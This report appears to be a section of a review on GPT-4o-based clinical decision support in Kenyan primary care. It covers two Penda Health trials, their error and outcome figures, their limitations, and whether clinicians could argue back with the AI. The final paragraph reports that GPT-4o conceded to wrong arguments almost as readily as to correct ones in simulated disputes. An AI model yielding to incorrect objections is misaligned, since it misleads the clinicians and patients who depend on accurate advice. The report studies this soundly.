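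Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. GPT-4o also raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so the developers raised the threshold for these alerts.

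Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda randomly gave it to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. The error rates in this table are calculated from the published reductions and apply to the main study period, which began after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

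| Errors in | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% (not significant) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% (not significant) |

In the first month, clinicians mostly didn't act on the alerts. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with AI and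 stayed at about 40% in the group without it. Clinicians with AI also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they had learned from earlier ones.

There are reasons to doubt the size of these improvements. The panel judged the written record, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so a clinician who examined a patient just as carefully but wrote less could have looked worse. Clinicians with AI also spent longer on each visit (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0), and some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

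The alert colours were informative but imperfect. The panel found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. One clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

### Fewer errors and the patients' health

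Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the group whose clinicians had AI, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of the patients. Patients' answers may also be a poor measure of good care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because some had wanted an antibiotic and were content to get it.

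In a second, independently run trial, experts therefore judged what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis.

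Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (interval 0.55 to 1.08). There were eight more failures with AI, but the adjusted odds were lower, probably because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. NPR reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more for every 1,000 patients.

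One explanation is that clinicians took only part of the advice. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision on how far to follow it was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians were discounting mostly sound objections, which is the opposite of automation bias. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. The earlier study did, and its diagnoses and treatments clearly improved only after the coaching began.

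Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care did. The panel rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. But clinicians with AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, at detecting and treating high blood pressure, or at recognising malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

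The control group may also have performed unusually well. The earlier study had ended only four days before the trial began, and clinicians who had used the tool in it could have kept what they learned. Clinicians from the two groups also worked side by side and could pass on advice.

Even a real reduction in errors might have been invisible, because most patients in primary care get better anyway. As co-author Alastair Denniston puts it in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, better reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes "that are very difficult to measure". A rough calculation shows how small. Suppose that a treatment error doubles a patient's risk of treatment failure, and that 2% of patients fail treatment when 57% of visits contain an error. If *r* is the risk without an error, then

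0.43*r* + 0.57 × 2*r* = 2%,

so *r* is about 1.27%. If the tool reduces treatment errors to 49% of visits, as in the earlier study, the overall failure rate falls to about 1.9%. That is one failure prevented for every 1,000 patients, or about five in the trial's whole AI group. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Co-author Bilal Mateen told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

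Even a small benefit would have justified the tool's price. Running GPT-4o cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, although the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance and it leaves out the cost of building and supporting the system. They attributed no serious harm to the tool, but 33 patients in the whole trial were hospitalised or died, too few to rule out a rare danger.

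### How much of this was argument

In most of these studies, the AI gave advice or raised an alert and the clinician decided what to do about it. Few let the clinician answer an objection and get a reply.

| Study | What the AI provided | How the clinician could answer back |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Replies to whatever the physician asked | By sending another message |
| Everett and colleagues | Its own analysis, a comparison and comments | In an optional conversation |
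| Cusacovich and colleagues | A changing list of diagnoses and suggested questions | No direct way |
| Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues | Alerts about the clinician's notes and plan | By changing the record |

At Penda, a clinician who disagrees with a red alert can acknowledge it and carry on, or add an explanation to the notes and hope the next check takes it into account. The clinician with the vomiting patient tried adding an explanation, without success. These alerts can catch a clinician's mistakes, but they give the clinician little chance to correct the AI's.

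Everett and colleagues came closest to testing a real exchange, but many of their physicians didn't take part in one. In the second-opinion group, 14 of 43 wrote nothing beyond the required case and answers. All 14 still changed some of their answers after reading the AI's analysis, so a written second opinion was evidently enough to make them reconsider. Only 3 of the 27 physicians in the first-opinion group wrote nothing extra. Physicians in this group hadn't yet recorded their own answers and may have used the conversation to work them out.

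We can't tell from these figures whether talking with the AI helped, because physicians chose whether to do it. To find out, researchers would have to show everyone the same diagnosis and objections, and let a randomly chosen half discuss them with the AI. Ma and colleagues' admissions experiment came close to this, but its participants weren't experts, and none of these medical trials tried it.

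The transcripts contain at least one useful correction. The AI claimed that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case did not say so. The AI replied, "You're absolutely correct", and noted that the recorded temperature of 99.6°F was below the threshold for a fever. The AI was right to concede here, but in Lopez and colleagues' simulated disputes, GPT-4o conceded to wrong arguments almost as readily as to correct ones.
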